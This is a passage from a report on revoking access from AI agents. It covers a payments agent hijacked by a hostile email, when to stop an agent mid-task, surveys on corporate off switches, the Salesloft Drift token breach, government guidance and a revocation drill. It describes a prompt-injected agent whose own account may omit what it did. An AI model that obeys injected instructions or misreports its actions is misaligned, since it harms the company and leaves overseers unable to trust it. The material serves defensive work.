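The list of what the agent did should come from the payment system, the mail server and the delegation ledger. The agent's own account is useful for finding things to check, but an agent that has followed hostile instructions may leave things out.

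Once staff have dealt with the hostile email, they can start a new copy of the agent under a new grant and epoch. The new grant covers the 48 invoices that still need processing, minus any from the supplier named in the email. For the rest of the day, it lets the agent propose payments but requires a person to release them. The agent should read each record again before acting on it. In 20 runs of Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, the service refused a write because a record or its approval had changed. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma read the current state before continuing in all 20, and they went on to make 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones.

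Staff could also finish the work by hand. If each of the 48 invoices takes five minutes and each of the 12 held payments takes two, one person needs 4 hours and 24 minutes. The company therefore has until 12:36 to decide whether to restart the agent. After that, it needs a second person or must leave some payments until the next day.

### Stopping now or at the next safe point

Stopping an agent mid-task can cause harm. If an agent moving customer records between two databases has deleted a record from the old one but not yet created it in the new one, stopping it then loses the record. Letting the agent finish the step avoids this, but gives a hijacked agent more time to act.

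Let *p* be the probability that the agent is acting harmfully, *H* the harm it could do before the next safe stopping point, and *I* the extra cost of interrupting it now instead of there. Stopping immediately is better when

*p* × *H* > *I*

Suppose the database agent could do 100,000 euros of harm before it finishes the current step, and interrupting it would cost 20,000 euros in repairs and lost business. The company should stop the agent immediately if *p* is above 20%. If a detector's flags are right 9% of the time, a flag would not justify an immediate stop, but it would justify stopping the agent at the end of the step. A leaked credential that someone is already using would justify an immediate stop.

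For the accounts-payable agent, *I* is close to zero because a half-entered payment takes a minute to tidy up. The team can therefore stop the agent on a fairly weak suspicion. If the suspension continues, the harm grows during the day as unpaid invoices accumulate and suppliers start to charge late fees, so someone should set a time to review the suspension.

Estimates of *p* and *H* will usually be rough, so a company may do better to reduce *I* when it designs the task. The database agent could create the new record before deleting the old one, so that an interruption leaves a duplicate instead of a missing record. The accounts-payable agent could finish each invoice before opening the next, so that stopping it leaves at most one half done.

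## What organisations can do today

Several of the controls described so far exist only as prototypes. But a company doesn't need new technology to give each agent an owner, delete its old keys or recheck queued payments before the 17:00 batch. Surveys suggest many companies have not taken such basic steps.

### How many companies can switch an agent off

In November 2026 the survey platform Gather asked 214 company leaders whether they could cut off a misbehaving agent. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two in three could not do it in one step. Only a third of the companies limited an agent's permissions to its current task. At more than a quarter, agents did most of their work without human approval.

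Part of the problem is that most of the companies let an agent log in as the employee it works for, and most use at least three sign-in methods. The accounts-payable agent might then appear as the analyst in the mail system, as a service account in the payment system and as an API key at the document service. The security team would have to recognise all three as the same agent to stop it completely.

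Companies that named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a one-step switch. This is a correlation, and the survey can't establish which came first. A company with a good security team may do both, and a company with only four agents will find both easy. Naming owners also doesn't guarantee that a company has the switch. If half the companies had named owners, the survey's figures would imply that about 50% of those companies and 17% of the others had a one-step switch.

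NewCore probably commissioned the survey, since the article's summary calls it "a NewCore survey" and the only person quoted is NewCore's chief executive. He recommends recording each agent's owner in the identity provider and issuing no credential to an agent without an owner. The advice is sensible whoever paid for the survey, because a spreadsheet of owners goes out of date when one of them leaves. The percentages deserve more caution. Even a random sample of 214 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and Zorz does not explain how Gather chose the respondents.

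The leaders' confidence is also a poor guide to how much control they have. Most said they could list every agent at their company, but six in ten of those leaders had found an unapproved agent in the past year. Half of all respondents named at least one action that they thought should need approval but that their agents could take without it.

Gartner (2025), a research firm, surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees in North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific. Three quarters were piloting, deploying or using some form of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. Gartner did not ask about off switches, so its survey cannot be used to check Gather's main result. It does indicate that agents were common more than a year earlier.

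### The Drift tokens

Businesses connect Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot, to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records. TechNadu's *Salesloft Breach Exploits OAuth Tokens for Salesforce Data Theft Campaign* gives the dates up to 20 August, based on statements from Google's threat researchers and Salesloft. The later dates come from *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, which collects the victims' accounts, and *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*, a notice from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

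| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Attackers began using stolen access and refresh tokens to enter customers' Salesforce systems. |
| 18 August | The reported period of data theft ended. |
| 20 August | Salesloft revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift's Salesforce connection, and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace. |
| 23 August | The software company Workday learned that the attack had affected it. It disconnected Drift and invalidated the app's tokens. |
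| 28 August | Google's security company Mandiant reported that attackers had also misused tokens for Drift's email application. Google revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace. |

The Salesforce tokens therefore worked for at least 12 days after the attackers first used them. Shorter-lived access tokens alone would not have helped much, because the attackers also had refresh tokens. Most of the 12 days probably passed before anyone knew the tokens needed to be revoked, so better detection would have saved more time than delivering the revocation faster.

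The central revocation cut off the Salesforce connection even for customers who did not yet know about the attack. But it did not cover the email tokens, which another company had to revoke. A company that withdraws an agent's access needs a list of every service the agent connects to, including those where nobody has yet seen misuse.

BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations through Salesloft Drift OAuth token* reports that Google's researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers". Both could be accurate, since 700 may be a small share of Salesforce's customers. The harm varied between organisations. Workday found that the attackers had not reached its customers' data, and the security company HackerOne credits its separation of data with protecting its vulnerability reports.

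Revoking the tokens did not remove every way back in. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the attackers kept a separate identity to regain access after losing the tokens. They also searched the stolen records for other credentials. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* reports that Google advised customers to revoke API keys, replace credentials and check whether the attackers had used any of them. Similarly, if the accounts-payable agent's mailbox contains a password for a supplier's website, that password still works after the 10:21 revocation.

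The attackers also deleted their query jobs to make detection harder, so a company should keep its main record of an agent's actions where the agent's credentials can't be used to alter it. Drift's language model seems to have played no part in the theft, so the case is good evidence of what attackers can do with a stolen agent credential, but not of how an agent behaves when someone revokes its access.

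### What six cyber agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the US agency CISA (2026) and five partners released on 1 May, lists many practices. This table shows the ones most directly related to withdrawing access.

| Recommendation | What it could mean for accounts payable |
|---|---|
| Verify identity and authorization for each request at a central decision point. | The payment gateway asks for a new decision on every payment. |
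| Use credentials that expire when the job is complete, and revoke extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. | The payment permission ends once the agent has queued the last invoice of the day. |
| Keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with those running, and refuse any that are missing from it. | The document-checking sub-agent needs its own entry. |
| Give every delegation an expiry time and record the chain of grants. | The sub-agent's access to a document ends after an hour, even if nobody revokes it. |
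| Restrict permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour. | An attempt to edit bank details makes the session read-only. |
| Develop and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from an agent's compromise. | The company rehearses the 10:21 revocation. |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the first recommendation with a customer-support agent. A company gives the agent broad access at start-up and connects it to a scheduling tool without reviewing the tool's privileges. After an attacker compromises the tool, the agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions and can use account functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

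The guidance sets no maximum revocation delay. A company could adopt every practice in the table and still need an hour to stop an agent. The company has to set its own limit, based on how much harm the agent could do before it is stopped.

The agencies are stricter about which tasks agents should do. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval before high-impact actions. Paying suppliers is hardly low-risk. Under this advice, a company would let the agent match invoices and propose payments, and have an employee release them. The employee could release one batch a day, with any changed bank details or unusual amounts listed first, instead of approving sixty payments separately. This is more cautious than letting a broker approve routine payments by rule, and it would cause little disruption because no payments leave before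 17:00 anyway.

In another notice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring and ways to interrupt or halt agents where necessary. These documents are recommendations and do not impose legal duties.

### The US standards project

NIST, the US standards agency, may eventually publish more detailed instructions. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in February how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They also asked whether authorization policies could change when an agent's context does, and how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They propose that NIST build working examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide.

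The project would cover agents inside an enterprise but initially leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It might therefore help with the accounts-payable agent but not with a scanning agent at an unfamiliar supplier. The paper lists SCIM among its candidate standards, as a possible way to revoke an agent's identity across many systems. It does not list the Shared Signals Framework for sending revocation events, but NIST invited suggestions for other standards, so the final guide may still include the framework.

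Galluzzo (2026) said in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session in November, that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The session still described the demonstration project as planned. The project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the centre now uses for AI.) The centre accepts further comments as it publishes each new document.

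NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on those comments, describes what companies are getting wrong. People share their own passwords with agents, or give them long-lived keys that anyone who finds them can use. They also run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, which makes it hard to keep a central register of agents. Each of these practices makes an agent's access harder to withdraw.

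The post also warns about elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent's tools ask the user for information during a task. An agent that gets a password this way can impersonate the user. Revoking the agent's token would not cancel that password, so the company would have to change it too. MCP's rules warn against using elicitation to request sensitive information.

A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. Companies can use these guidelines while they wait for the guide on agents.

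### Questions for suppliers

A company's revocation delay also depends on the products it buys. For each product the agent can reach, the company should check the technical documentation for what an administrator can revoke, how long revocation may take, and which accounts or applications it does not cover.

Microsoft's documented delays, for example, range from minutes to a day depending on which change an administrator makes, so the employee on duty at 10:21 needs to know which change to make. If a product's documentation doesn't state the delay, the company should measure it.

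If one product is much slower than the rest, the team can shorten the overall delay by blocking the agent's network route to it, but only if the agent has no other route there.

In its advice on agent permissions, Microsoft recommends a shutdown mechanism that "actually invalidates credentials and tokens". Closing the agent's window or stopping its process doesn't meet that standard. Microsoft also warns that revocation becomes slow and incomplete when several agents share a secret. It suggests that companies list their agents' identities, remove broad roles and set up complete logs within 30 to 90 days, before they deploy more agents. A small finance department can start with simpler changes, such as giving the accounts-payable agent its own account and a named owner, deleting any keys it no longer needs, and making the payment system check the agent's grant again just before 17:00.

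### A revocation drill for accounts payable

Microsoft advises teams to practise disabling an agent's identity, replacing its credentials and reversing its actions. Before the drill, the organisation has to decide what "revoke this agent" means. API Evangelist (2026), a site about software interfaces, points out that it could mean one token, one run, every sub-agent, every running job or everything the run created. If nobody has decided, the revocation command can work as its developers intended and still leave a job running. In this drill, "revoke this agent" covers the task grant and all the work that depends on it.

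The company runs a test copy of the agent on its real systems, with a fictitious supplier whose bank account belongs to the company. A small program called a probe holds the same credentials as the test copy and its sub-agent. Every second, the probe sends a harmless request to each system those credentials can reach. The probe is necessary because a language model may stop trying after a refusal, which would make the revocation look more effective than it is. The probe should run on a protected machine because its credentials are real.

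1. At 10:00 the test copy starts work. It queues three payments of one euro, hands a document to its sub-agent, schedules a retry for 14:00 and asks an outside scanning service to report back later.
2. At 10:20 staff send it an email with new bank details for the fictitious supplier.
3. At 10:21 the employee on duty decides to withdraw the task grant and does so. This should be whoever would handle a real alert, not the engineer who built the system. The clock starts at the decision.
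4. The probe continues until every system has refused it for ten minutes.
5. Staff list what the test copy did, using the records of the payment system, the mail server and the delegation ledger. They also list any passwords or keys that it could have read.
6. An employee approves one of the three queued payments again and leaves the other two on hold.
7. At 14:00 the scheduled retry runs. The scanning service also sends its report.
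8. At 17:00 the payment system prepares the batch.
9. Staff start a new copy under a new grant, and the probe tries the old credentials once more.

The pass criteria below are suggestions for this company and do not come from a standard.

| Measurement | Pass |
|---|---|
| Actions needed to withdraw access | One, by the employee on duty |
| Time from the decision to the last request accepted by the payment system | At most 30 seconds |
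| The same for mail and documents | At most 5 minutes |
| Gateways that have not confirmed enforcement | None after 30 seconds, or the team blocks them another way within 5 minutes |
| Successful actions by the sub-agent, the 14:00 retry or the scanning report after these limits | None |
| Test payments in the 17:00 batch | Only the one that an employee approved again |
| Other people and agents who lose access | None |
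| Actions missing from the staff's list | None |
| Old credentials that work after the restart | None |

Thirty seconds is acceptable here because the money does not leave until 17:00. An agent that makes one call every two seconds could queue 15 more payments in those 30 seconds, worth up to 75,000 euros at the coalition's limit of 5,000 euros each. The check before the batch would still stop them. If the company paid suppliers instantly, it would need to check the grant in the same step as each payment.

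The drill should use evidence from the payment system itself, since a gateway may confirm a revocation that it has not enforced. Staff can repeat the drill with one gateway disconnected. The team passes if it notices the missing confirmation and blocks the agent's route to the payment system. Staff can also stop the decision service and check that the agent's payments are refused while it can still read data for a few minutes. They can also run the drill when the agent's owner is on holiday.

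One successful drill is weak evidence. If a revocation fails with probability *q*, the chance that *n* drills all succeed is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* successes, the highest failure rate still consistent with the results at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is about 53% after four drills, 22% after 12 and 5% after 60, assuming that the drills are independent and the systems stay the same. A company that rehearses once a quarter would need 15 years to complete 60 drills. It can instead automate the narrow part, in which a test copy gets a grant, loses it and tries to queue a payment. If this test runs every working day, the company will reach 60 in 12 weeks. It can then run the full drill, with the employee on duty and the 17:00 batch, once a quarter and after any major change to the agent or the systems it uses.
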